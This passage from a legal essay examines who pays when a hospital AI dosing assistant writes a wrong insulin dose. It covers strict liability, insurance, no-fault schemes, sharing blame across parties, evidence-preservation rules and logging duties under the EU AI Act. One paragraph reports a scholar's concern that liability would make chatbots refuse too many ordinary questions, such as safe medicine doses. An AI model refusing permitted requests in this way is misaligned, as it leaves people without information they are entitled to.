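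Under negligence, the patient bears that loss because nobody was careless. Under full strict liability, the developer would pay for every injury its product caused, with or without a defect. Existing product liability law falls between the two because it requires a defect.

### Care, price and use

The earlier figures for the dose check show what each rule does to the developer's precautions.

| Per order | No check | Check | Check and a further improvement |
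|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of precautions | $0 | $0.20 | $0.70 |
| Expected harm | $1.00 | $0.10 | $0 |
| Total | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.70 |

If courts never made mistakes, the developer would choose the check alone under either rule. Under strict liability, it pays the total cost, so it picks the option with the lowest total. Under negligence, it adds the check to avoid liability and does nothing more. Strict liability would not have prevented this patient's overdose, but it would have required the developer to compensate the patient.

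Courts make mistakes, especially when a failure leaves little evidence. Suppose only one injured patient in ten could prove that the developer had carelessly left out the check. Leaving it out would then cost the developer $0.10 per order in damages, which is less than the $0.20 the check costs, so negligence law would give it no financial reason to add the check. Strict liability would still give it one even if half of all patients failed to prove that the assistant wrote the wrong dose, because the developer would pay $0.50 per order without the check and $0.25 with it.

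Strict liability adds at least $0.10 to the price of each order, so a hospital might stop using the assistant for simple orders that an ordinary form could handle. Under negligence, the price leaves out the harm from failures that nobody can yet prevent, so hospitals may use the assistant where it isn't worth the risk. Strict liability also encourages research into these failures, because a developer that already pays $0.10 per order for them gains if it can invent a cheaper way to stop them.

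### Benefits that go to other people

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its product does, but the developer rarely receives all the benefit. Ramakrishnan considers this a powerful objection to strict liability in general, and a particularly strong one for general-purpose AI.

The insulin figures show how the problem could arise. Staff who copy orders by hand get 1 in 1,000 wrong, which, at the same rate of injury, causes an average of $2.00 in harm to patients per order. The assistant cuts that to $0.10. Suppose the assistant costs the hospital $0.15 more per order than hand copying, and the hospital pays for only a tenth of the harm its staff cause because most injured patients never claim. Under negligence, the hospital spends $0.15 to save $0.20 in claims, so it buys the assistant. Under strict liability, the assistant's price rises by $0.10, so the hospital would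 spend $0.25 to save $0.20. It goes back to hand copying, and the average harm to patients rises by $1.90 per order.

That result depends as much on how lenient the law is about hand copying as on how strict it is about software. If the hospital had to pay for all the harm its staff caused, it would buy the assistant under either rule.

Ramakrishnan is also concerned that if developers must pay whenever someone uses a chatbot's answer to harm themselves, they will make chatbots refuse too often. For example, a chatbot might refuse too many questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. He adds that liability has probably driven socially valuable products, such as vaccines, off the market.

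The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, answers that governments should subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development directly. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the chatbot's answers, because each risky answer would still expose the developer to liability, however large the subsidy. A subsidy aimed at particular answers would be very hard to run.

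Ramakrishnan's objection is weaker for the dosing assistant, which has one narrow job and whose developer cannot avoid liability by making it refuse to write doses. He thinks it might be right for a developer to pay without proof of fault when a medical chatbot gives plainly inaccurate information, though not when it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong. But his reason, as in his malfunction proposal, is that clear malfunctions usually indicate carelessness. That reason does not help a patient when the developer has proved that it was careful.

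Weil is mainly concerned with much larger harms. The form of strict liability that Ramakrishnan discusses would cover harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, but not from a misplaced zero. Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability deters poorly when the harm could bankrupt the developer. He imagines a company with $5 billion in assets that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from his figures.

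| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss, capped at its assets | Developer's total under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but under strict liability the developer picks the basic one. If negligence law required the advanced programme, the developer would adopt it, because $50 million with no liability is cheaper than $60 million. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. That looks doubtful on his own figures, because a developer that cared only about expected cost would risk bankruptcy at an expected cost of $60 million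 rather than spend $200 million to comply.

Weil proposes addressing the bankruptcy problem with punitive damages, which punish or deter rather than compensate. Courts would award them in smaller cases that reveal the same danger, while the developer can still pay.

### Vladeck's rule for unexplained accidents

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, makes the best-known argument for strict liability when nobody can find a fault. He thinks existing law can handle most driverless-car accidents, including Toyota-style cases in which a pattern of failures points to a defect. The difficult cases are rare accidents that no one can trace to a defect. In his example, a car instructed to avoid hitting people at all costs brakes gently and hits a pedestrian.

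For these cases he proposes strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault". He doesn't argue that driverless cars are unusually dangerous, since he expects them to be safer than human drivers. He gives four other reasons:

- It is unfair to leave a blameless person with the loss.
- The companies that created the car can absorb the cost or spread it through prices.
- Money should go to injured people instead of to lawyers and experts searching for a fault that may not exist.
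- Companies can plan and innovate more easily under a predictable rule.

The argument from predictability applies especially well to stochastic failures, because a developer that knows its residual failure rate can budget for $20,000 of harm a year at a hospital with 200,000 orders. Legal costs would fall less than Vladeck hopes, because the patient would still have to prove that the assistant, rather than a nurse, wrote the 40.

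Herbosch's fairness argument is strongest for people who had no choice about the technology. He contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know AI is involved. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, goes further, arguing that even a reasonable person can wrong someone by handing a task that calls for human care to a machine that cannot care. That would make the hospital a more natural defendant than the developer, because the hospital owed the patient care and delegated part of it.

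Strict liability can also weaken a patient's reasons to be careful. In *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, Chan (2026) models an AI system that acts as a doctor and shows that the best rule depends on whether the medical record can distinguish the system's errors from a patient's failure to follow instructions. If it can, the law can hold the developer responsible for the errors alone. If it can't, the payments that give the developer a reason to prevent errors also insure patients against their own choices. This is a problem for someone who takes insulin at home and may skip a meal, but it hardly applies to a hospital patient who receives an injection from a nurse.

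### Whether the patient already has insurance

Vladeck's cost-spreading argument assumes that the patient would otherwise bear the loss alone. Many patients have health or disability insurance, and *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (Geistfeld, 2026) argues that supporters of strict liability have largely overlooked the implications of this coverage.

Suppose the patient's own insurance covers $70,000 of the $100,000 loss. If the developer is strictly liable, its insurer must cover the full $100,000, so two policies insure the same $70,000. Patients pay for one through their premiums and for the other through the price of hospital care. Liability insurance is also an expensive way to compensate people. The American tort scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin cite a study of car accident cases in which injured people received 52 per cent of what the system spent. At that rate,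 compensating patients for $0.10 of harm per order would cost nearly $0.20.

Geistfeld concludes that strict liability can leave potential victims worse off unless it improves safety by more than it adds to the cost of insurance. Whether it does so here depends on whether the developer would have added the dose check anyway. If so, strict liability brings no immediate gain in safety and costs about $0.10 more per order. If the developer would have left the check out because patients could so rarely prove carelessness, strict liability saves $0.70 per order, which easily justifies the extra cost. Geistfeld's argument against strict liability is therefore strong where courts can already hold developers to account, but weak where irreproducible failures defeat most negligence claims.

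In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same insurance policies. Health insurers do not charge people more for exposure to risky AI products, so consumers have no financial reason to avoid them or demand safer ones. Logue would therefore make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI systems, including medical ones, through a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation. He would exclude financial advice because a market crash harms every client at once and no insurer could cover it.

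That exception could matter for medical AI too. Random dosing errors are scattered and easy to insure, but a bad update could cause the same error in 500 hospitals in one week. Some insurers already exclude certain AI incidents from their policies, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). The think tank CSIS argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that good insurance would push companies towards safer practices through lower premiums. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are more optimistic and expect insurers to fill the gap, as they have for earlier kinds of liability. They are probably right about random dosing errors, since insurers can count them and estimate their cost.

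### Paying the victim first

Some proposals separate paying the victim from deciding who was responsible. In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, Sie (2025) objects that strict enterprise liability stretches tort law beyond its proper limits. That objection does not apply to a compensation scheme outside tort.

In 2019, Abraham and Rabin proposed such a scheme for automated vehicles and called it Manufacturer Enterprise Responsibility. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, it would begin once highly automated vehicles made up 25 per cent of the fleet. Manufacturers would pay for every bodily injury "arising out of the operation" of their vehicles, whether or not the vehicle had a defect. Passengers, pedestrians and cyclists would recover medical bills, lost wages and fixed sums for serious pain and suffering. In return, they would lose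 the right to sue the manufacturer. An owner who negligently failed to install a software update would not be covered for injuries this caused, but the fund would have to prove the negligence.

Abraham and Rabin considered making vehicle owners insure themselves instead, but rejected the idea because owners have no control over how the car drives. Manufacturers can improve the system and will do so if they pay for its accidents. Abraham and Rabin also expect a no-fault scheme to cost less to run, and cite an estimate that administration would take about seven cents of every dollar. Vladeck is sceptical of no-fault systems because the ones American states introduced for ordinary cars did not reduce costs as supporters had hoped.

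Great Britain chose a different arrangement in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a public road, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the vehicle's own user. Injured people do not have to prove a defect or anyone's carelessness. The insurer can pay less if the injured person was partly to blame. The policy can exclude an owner's claim if the owner made forbidden changes to the software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

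After paying, the insurer can recover the money from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. That claim may be as hard to prove as the victim's would have been, but an insurer is much better equipped to bring it because it can hire experts and may have records of many similar accidents that it can use to calculate a failure rate.

If nobody was careless and the car had no defect, the insurer has nobody to claim against. The loss then falls on vehicle owners through their premiums, whereas under Abraham and Rabin's scheme it would fall on the manufacturer. The British model therefore compensates the victim but gives manufacturers less reason to reduce residual failures.

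Either model could work for hospital dosing, but much would depend on how the trigger is worded. A scheme that covered injuries "caused by the AI system" would still require the patient to show that the assistant wrote the 40. If the scheme instead covered any wrong dose in an order that passed through the assistant, the patient would need only the doctor's order and the chart. The fund would then sometimes pay for nurses' typing errors, which seems acceptable if it avoids a dispute over who wrote the number.

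Missed diagnoses would be much harder to cover. A car accident is easy to recognise, but a patient with an undetected tumour was already ill, and someone would have to decide how much of the later harm the AI system caused. A no-fault scheme is therefore more promising for wrong doses than for medical AI in general.

### When several parties shaped the output

Investigators may find that several parties contributed to a failure. Suppose the developer trained a sound model and supplied a dose check. A vendor built the assistant around the model, wrote its prompt and set a high temperature. The hospital disabled the check because it raised false alarms, and a nurse approved the dose of 40. Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan lead the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, and Geistfeld lists responsibility along the supply chain among the project's hard questions.

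To measure how much each change mattered, an expert can test the assistant under all four combinations of settings. The table shows hypothetical results in wrong doses per 20,000 orders.

| | Check on | Check off |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended temperature | 1 | 10 |
| Vendor's temperature | 5 | 50 |

With both changes in place, the assistant makes 50 errors. Restoring the recommended temperature would prevent 40 of them, or 80 per cent, and switching the check back on would prevent 45, or 90 per cent. Each change therefore probably caused the patient's injury. The two percentages add up to 170 per cent, so a court cannot use them as shares of the damages.

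One fair way to divide the errors is to average each change's effect over both possible orders. If the vendor's change comes first, it adds 4 errors and the hospital's then adds 45. If the hospital's comes first, it adds 9 and the vendor's then adds 40. The vendor's average is therefore 22 errors and the hospital's is 27. The one remaining error is the residual failure that nobody could have prevented. No court has to use this method. English courts divide damages as they find "just and equitable" and also consider how blameworthy each party was. A hospital that switched off the check despite a written warning might pay much more than its share of the errors.

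*Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) points out that medical AI systems can perform very differently from place to place. The expert should therefore test all four combinations on this hospital's orders rather than rely on the developer's national figures.

The nurse's approval will probably not excuse the others. A hospital generally has to pay for its employees' carelessness, and it is foreseeable that a busy nurse will sometimes approve a wrong dose. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a law firm's outlook, suggests that companies may reduce their litigation risk by making clear that AI tools only support independent medical judgment. This defence would be unconvincing if the vendor had sold the assistant as a way to save nurses the time spent checking orders.

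### Collecting the money and passing on the cost

Where liability is joint and several, the patient can collect the full $100,000 from any liable defendant, which can then seek contributions from the others. Where it is only several, each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose the court assigns 55 per cent to the hospital and 45 per cent to the vendor, and the vendor is bankrupt. The hospital pays the full $100,000 if liability is joint and several, but only $55,000 if it is several, which leaves the patient $45,000 short.

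English law generally makes defendants who cause the same damage jointly and severally liable. American states vary. California, for example, applies joint liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering. The EU's 2024 product liability directive imposes joint and several liability on manufacturers liable for the same damage, and they cannot reduce what they owe the patient by blaming someone else's contribution, such as the nurse's approval.

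A defendant that pays has a right of recourse, which lets it reclaim money from others who were also responsible. Vladeck notes that this right may be worthless in an unexplained accident, because a manufacturer that cannot identify the cause cannot show that a supplier's component was to blame, and so bears the whole loss. He suggests adapting common enterprise liability, so that all the companies that worked together on the product would be jointly liable without proof that any of them did wrong. This would probably suit the dosing assistant, because the developer and vendor hold the settings and records, and can agree in advance how to share losses they cannot explain.

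Companies often make such agreements through indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses. Abraham and Rabin rely on indemnities to keep component makers careful. Under their scheme, a tyre supplier would be immune from lawsuits, but the car maker could require it by contract to pay for accidents its tyres caused.

Indemnities can also move costs to parties that can do little to reduce them. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that software companies usually disclaim all liability in their contracts, though cloud companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses. The essay proposes protecting AI companies from tort claims in exchange for having AI systems negotiate these terms for each use, and it predicts that a hospital would get worse terms than a florist. If a hospital had to reimburse the developer for every wrong dose, strict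 liability would give the developer much less reason to lower its failure rate. The patient did not sign the contract, so replacing tort claims with contracts would be fair only if the contracts guaranteed compensation for outsiders. The essay allows for such terms but does not specify them.

Changes to the product can also shift liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that negligently fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases. He argues that the university may properly be liable to a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis, but the developer should not be unless it had reason to expect carelessness. American courts similarly tend to protect the maker of a sound component when another company builds it into a defective product.

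Under the EU directive, a company counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not change. The vendor is probably a manufacturer because it built and sold the finished assistant. The hospital's position depends partly on how it disabled the check. If the developer provided an off switch and considered its use in the risk assessment, switching off the check was probably not a substantial modification, although it may have been negligent. If the hospital's engineers removed the check from the code, the hospital looks more like a manufacturer. It could still argue that it only used the altered assistant internally and never put a new product on the market or into service, but the directive is unclear on that point.

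## What happens in court when the records are missing

By the time the insulin patient finds a lawyer, there may be no log showing what wrote the 40. The developer may have deleted the log on schedule, or the hospital may never have switched logging on. Courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence (spoliation), but usually only if that party already had a duty to keep it.

### When the duty to preserve begins

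In US federal courts, the duty to preserve evidence begins when a lawsuit is pending or reasonably foreseeable. That test comes from case law. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence but doesn't change the test, according to an article in the journal *Judicature* also titled *Rule 37(e)*.

Suppose the overdose happens on 1 March, the hospital and the developer each delete logs after 30 days, and the patient's lawyer first writes to them on 1 June. The hospital should have kept its log, because its staff knew in March that a wrong dose had seriously injured a patient and could easily have foreseen a claim. If nobody told the developer about the overdose before June, it could not have foreseen this claim and probably did nothing wrong by deleting its log. A patient who suspects a software error should therefore write to both immediately.

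A developer that expects a certain number of wrong doses every year probably does not have to preserve its records for that reason alone, even though foreseeing errors as a class can be enough for negligence. The patient could argue that such a developer should expect lawsuits too, but in *Micron Technology v. Rambus* (2011), a federal appeals court held that a distant possibility of litigation does not trigger the duty to preserve evidence. Otherwise, nearly every manufacturer would have to keep all its records indefinitely.

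### What Rule 37(e) allows

The rule applies when a party should have preserved electronic information for litigation, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and nobody can restore or replace it. The judge's options then depend on whether the party meant to destroy the evidence.

- If the loss was careless and harms the other side's case, the judge can order only what is needed to repair that harm. For example, the judge could let the patient tell the jury that the hospital lost the log.
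- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the judge can tell the jury that it may or must presume the information was unfavourable, which lawyers call an adverse inference. The judge can also decide the whole case against that party.

Allman (2024) calls the second condition "specific intent". A judge who finds intent still does not have to impose a severe sanction, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another *Judicature* article.

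Before 2015, some federal courts allowed an adverse inference against a party that lost evidence through carelessness. The committee that drafted the current rule rejected this approach. People who destroy evidence deliberately usually do so because it would hurt them, whereas evidence lost by accident could have helped either side.

A simple calculation supports the committee. If there is a 45 per cent chance that the assistant made the error, as in the earlier case, it made the error in 450 of 1,000 such cases. Suppose a dishonest developer reads every log, then destroys 60 per cent of those showing that the assistant made the error and 10 per cent of the rest. Of the 325 cases with missing logs, the assistant made the error in 270, or 83 per cent. If a 30-day timer deletes every log instead, the chance that the assistant made the error stays at 45 per cent.

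The rule therefore treats a missing log correctly as evidence, but it gives developers a reason not to keep logs. In 100 of these cases, complete logs would let 45 patients show that the assistant made the error, and if each won $100,000, the developer would pay $4.5 million. If the timer has deleted the logs, none of the 100 patients can show that the assistant was more likely than not responsible, so the developer pays nothing. Deleting logs increases the developer's liability only where patients have other good evidence. If that evidence made the assistant's responsibility 70 per cent likely in each case, a developer without logs would lose all 100 cases instead of the 70 it would lose with complete logs.

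A developer that never made a log is even safer. According to the committee's note, which e-Discovery Team reproduces, the rule applies only when information is lost, so it does not cover a log that never existed. A judge also cannot use the court's inherent authority or state law to get around the rule's limits. Even if another law required the developer to keep the log, breaking that law would not necessarily breach the separate duty to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. The EU presumption of defect for withheld evidence has the same gap, because a developer cannot withhold a log it does not have.

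Rule 37(e) covers only electronic evidence, so a hospital that shredded a printout of the order could face harsher sanctions than one that deleted the file. State courts, where many injury claims begin, follow their own rules, and some allow an adverse inference when a party carelessly loses evidence.

The patient can still make one modest argument, that a developer with no logs should not be able to tell a jury that nothing in its records points to the assistant. This follows the judge's reasoning in Ida St. John's case against Toyota that if software does not record faults, the lack of a recorded fault does not show that there were none.

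### The German duty to check every bottle

German courts have gone further for one kind of product, reusable bottles of fizzy water. When one explodes, it may be impossible to tell whether the glass was damaged at the factory or in the customer's cellar. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), dealt with such a case in *VI ZR 158/94* (1995). A nine-year-old girl seriously injured her eye in 1990 when a bottle exploded as she was about to pick it up.

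In a claim based on fault, the girl would ordinarily have had to prove that the bottle was already damaged when it left the factory. But the BGH confirmed that if the bottler has breached its *Befundsicherungspflicht*, or duty to secure findings, the burden can shift to the bottler to prove that the damage happened later.

To meet this duty, a bottler needs a system that checks the condition of every bottle, as far as this is possible and reasonable. The company in this case used several visual inspections, a machine that scanned the base and neck, and a pressure test. The BGH doubted that this was enough. The line handled 15,000 bottles an hour, so inspectors had to judge about four a second while also looking for dirt and bad labels. The pressure test used 5 bar, although bottles of thinner glass were tested at 5.5 to 6 bar. The BGH sent the claim for pain and suffering back to the lower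 court. The girl won her claim for financial losses under Germany's strict liability statute, which already required the producer to prove that the defect arose later.

In 1992 the BGH explained that a bottler must inspect every bottle and remove the bad ones but does not have to record the results, even though the German name of the duty suggests that it does. German medical law does require records. If a hospital fails to record an important treatment step, the court presumes that the hospital never took it.

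A court that extended the bottle rule to the dosing assistant would therefore ask whether the developer checked each order before it reached the chart. A developer with a good dose check could meet the duty without keeping logs. Without such a check, the developer would have to prove that hospital staff or another hospital program turned the 4 into a 40, which it could rarely do without a record. The patient would no longer have to prove what caused the error, the hardest question in the case.

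The rule would also encourage logging indirectly, because a developer can hardly prove without a log that its software checked a particular order last March. A bottler, by contrast, can prove that it inspects its bottles by showing an expert the production line.

This would considerably extend the German cases, which concern a product with a specific, long-known danger. The bottle also passed through other hands after it left the factory, whereas the assistant may run unchanged on the developer's own servers. The comparison works better if the court looks at the written order, which passes through other software and other people. Even then, reversing the burden of proof is easiest to justify where a check on each order was cheap and the developer omitted it.

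### Tesla's missing crash data

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran off the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, and had looked away to pick up a phone he had dropped. Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla.

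The claimants wanted the "snapshot", a file that recorded what the car had detected before the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had sent the snapshot to Tesla within moments and then marked its own copy for deletion. When the claimants asked for crash data in May 2023, Tesla searched its servers and said it could not find the file.

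The claimants recovered the data snapshot only because the Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's computers. The claimants obtained the computers in August 2024, and that October a hacker working for them found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the computer's memory, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the file. Tesla later acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

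The claimants asked Judge Beth Bloom to enter judgment against Tesla or to treat the car's defect as proved. She refused both in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found that Tesla had been negligent but did not find that it had deliberately hidden or destroyed data, and the claimants now had the file three months before trial. Tesla had to pay the costs of recovering and testing it. Rule 37(e) did not apply, because the evidence had been recovered.

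Some of the testimony is hard to reconcile with that finding. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a manager on the Autopilot team said someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the server copy. Intent is hard to prove even when the company's own staff testify under oath, but it is easier to prove when the company's excuse is obviously poor. Electrek reports that in a separate Florida case, a judge found a "willful and/or intentional misrepresentation" after Tesla failed to produce thousands of pages that its own witness said anyone could find by clicking on links.

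The snapshot became important evidence at the trial. The claimants used it to make a video that showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, the speed given in Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The claimants argued that the car should have warned McGee, while Tesla argued that he could have reacted if he had been watching the road.

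In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the judgment in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending and reports that the Chamber, a business lobby, asked the appeals court in July to throw out the verdict.

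Because the snapshot survived, nobody had to reproduce the car's error. If it had been lost for good, the judge's finding of mere negligence would have ruled out an adverse inference. The claimants would then have had to go to trial without their best evidence, as they were preparing to do in 2024. The insulin patient is in a worse position, because a hosted assistant may leave no second copy with the police or anyone else. When a company holds the only copy of a record and knows that someone has been injured, it should bear the risk of losing that record, even by accident.

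But a court should not assume that a missing record would have defeated the company's defence. Tesla's lawyer, for example, told the jury that the snapshot was "amazingly helpful" to its defence. If the loss was accidental, a fair remedy would be to make the company prove the particular fact the record would have settled, rather than decide the whole case against it.

### The order to keep ChatGPT logs

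The copyright dispute between news publishers and OpenAI raised the question of how much data an AI company must keep once someone sues it. The New York Times sued in December 2023, and the publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it had used their articles.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep everything and instead asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang then ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had requested the deletion or privacy laws might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). Days later, she refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights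 For Companies* (2025).

OpenAI objected in June that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. The two sides later agreed to end the duty to save new logs as of 26 September, and the court approved the agreement in the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue saving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named.

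The argument then moved to access and sanctions. In January 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised logs (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). In March, Wang added 88 million logs but put off deciding whether to sanction the company (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

The publishers asked for sanctions again in July, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" and said it was protecting its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). That motion appears to be undecided. At the start of November, the publishers were also still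 waiting for a ruling on whether the case needs a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A decision on sanctions could show how Rule 37(e) applies to an AI company's logs, because the 2025 agreement left the parties' obligations under that rule intact.

The May order came more than 16 months after the lawsuit began and protected only logs that still existed. It would not have helped a patient who needed a log that the system had already deleted after 30 days. But OpenAI's privacy objection to the publishers' request, which covered the conversations of millions of strangers, would carry little weight against a patient seeking the record of their own treatment.

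How much a company should keep also depends on what the claimant is trying to prove. A sample is enough to estimate a failure rate. If a dosing system errs once in 20,000 orders, for example, 20 million anonymised orders would contain about 1,000 errors. But those orders can't show what wrote the 40 in this particular order. A court should therefore be reluctant to blame a company for deleting strangers' conversations at their request, and much more willing to blame it for losing the record of an injury that someone had reported. A claimant who asked for the deletion should bear the loss.

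### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when a court puts the risk of missing evidence on someone who never had that evidence. From 1999, Post Office branches used an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often blamed the subpostmaster who ran it. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025).

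Many of Horizon's faults were intermittent. In one that came to light in 2015, a subpostmaster recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash and the screen seemed to freeze. Each further press of the key recorded the transfer again, and the accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist. Someone who tried to demonstrate a fault like this in court would probably have seen the system work normally.

Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement on the Law Commission's advice. The Post Office had argued for the change, according to *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* (Solicitors Journal). Courts returned to an older presumption that computers "were operating correctly at the material time" (Mason, 2025, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*).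 Defendants could rebut it with evidence of a fault, but when the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters using records from Horizon, its accounting system, it and its supplier, Fujitsu, held most of that evidence. The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon had been unreliable, and Parliament quashed the remaining convictions in 2024.

The presumption is especially misleading for rare errors. Suppose the dosing assistant gets one order in 20,000 wrong. In a million orders, it would write 50 wrong doses. At the error rates used earlier, staff would write 20 and another hospital program 10. The court hears only about those 80 orders, and the assistant caused 62.5 per cent of them, so presuming that it worked would be wrong more often than not, even though it gets 99.995 per cent of all orders right. Horizon's accounts were also right most of the time, but the courts were looking at the branches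 where money seemed to be missing.

Changing the presumption would not have prevented every wrongful conviction, because the Post Office also failed to disclose evidence of bugs. It would also be impractical to make every party prove that every computer worked, including the till that printed a receipt. A better rule would require that proof only when someone points to a specific discrepancy, such as an order for 4 and a chart entry of 40. The party relying on the computer would then have to produce records from the time of the error, and bear the consequences if it had kept none.

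From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice sought views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. The government that issued the paper left office in 2026, and no change in the law appears to have followed. The review covered only criminal cases, although the presumption can also apply in civil ones.

In an English claim over the insulin overdose, the developer could ask the court to presume that its assistant was working, and the supplier of the hospital's other software could ask for the same. If neither had kept logs and the court agreed to both requests, only the doctor and the nurse would be left as possible causes of the overdose.

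## Recording duties already in law

Courts can penalise a company for losing a log but can do little if it never made one. Legislatures can require logs, as the EU has done for high-risk AI systems and several governments have done for cars. To explain why the dosing assistant wrote 40, an expert would want the full input, the output, the model version, the settings and the random seed. No major recording law in force in December 2026 clearly requires a developer to keep all five.

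### What the EU AI Act requires in a log

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires logs only from systems that it classifies as high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves one of the purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, policing or border control. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law requires an independent body to assess, such as a medical device.

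Annex III does not mention insulin dosing, so the assistant is high-risk only if it counts as a medical device or a safety component of one. Software that supplies information for treatment decisions is usually a medical device and usually needs outside assessment. The developer could argue that the doctor chooses the dose and the assistant only types it. If that argument succeeded, the Act would not require any log. The argument should fail for an assistant that reads the patient's chart and interprets handwriting, because both tasks affect the dose.

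Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, or that help the developer and the deployer monitor the system in use.

For most systems, Article 12 does not list what a log must contain. A developer could record the time of each order, the user's name and any error messages, and argue that this was enough. Such a log would show that the assistant handled an order at 9:00, but it would not reveal a wrong digit, because a wrong digit does not trigger an error message.

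A stricter reading makes more sense, because a wrong dose is the most obvious risk of a dosing tool, and a log that cannot reveal one hardly helps anyone identify risks. On this reading, the log must contain at least the dose the assistant received and the dose it wrote, the records the patient most needs. The log would still not have to include the seed or the number of requests on the server, which engineers need to explain an error but not to notice one.

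Article 12 is specific about one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can, for example, compare the faces of people in a street with a police watchlist. Its log must contain at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Someone the police arrested because of a false match could ask an expert to rerun the comparison with the same image and database. But the list does not include the software version or the score at which the system declares a match, so the expert might be testing a different system. The list also leaves out images that produced no match, so if the system overlooks a wanted man who then attacks someone, the image that would show the failure may no longer exist.

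### When the logging rules start

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July. The duties to make and keep logs now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, including medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The Act would therefore not require a log if the insulin overdose happened today.

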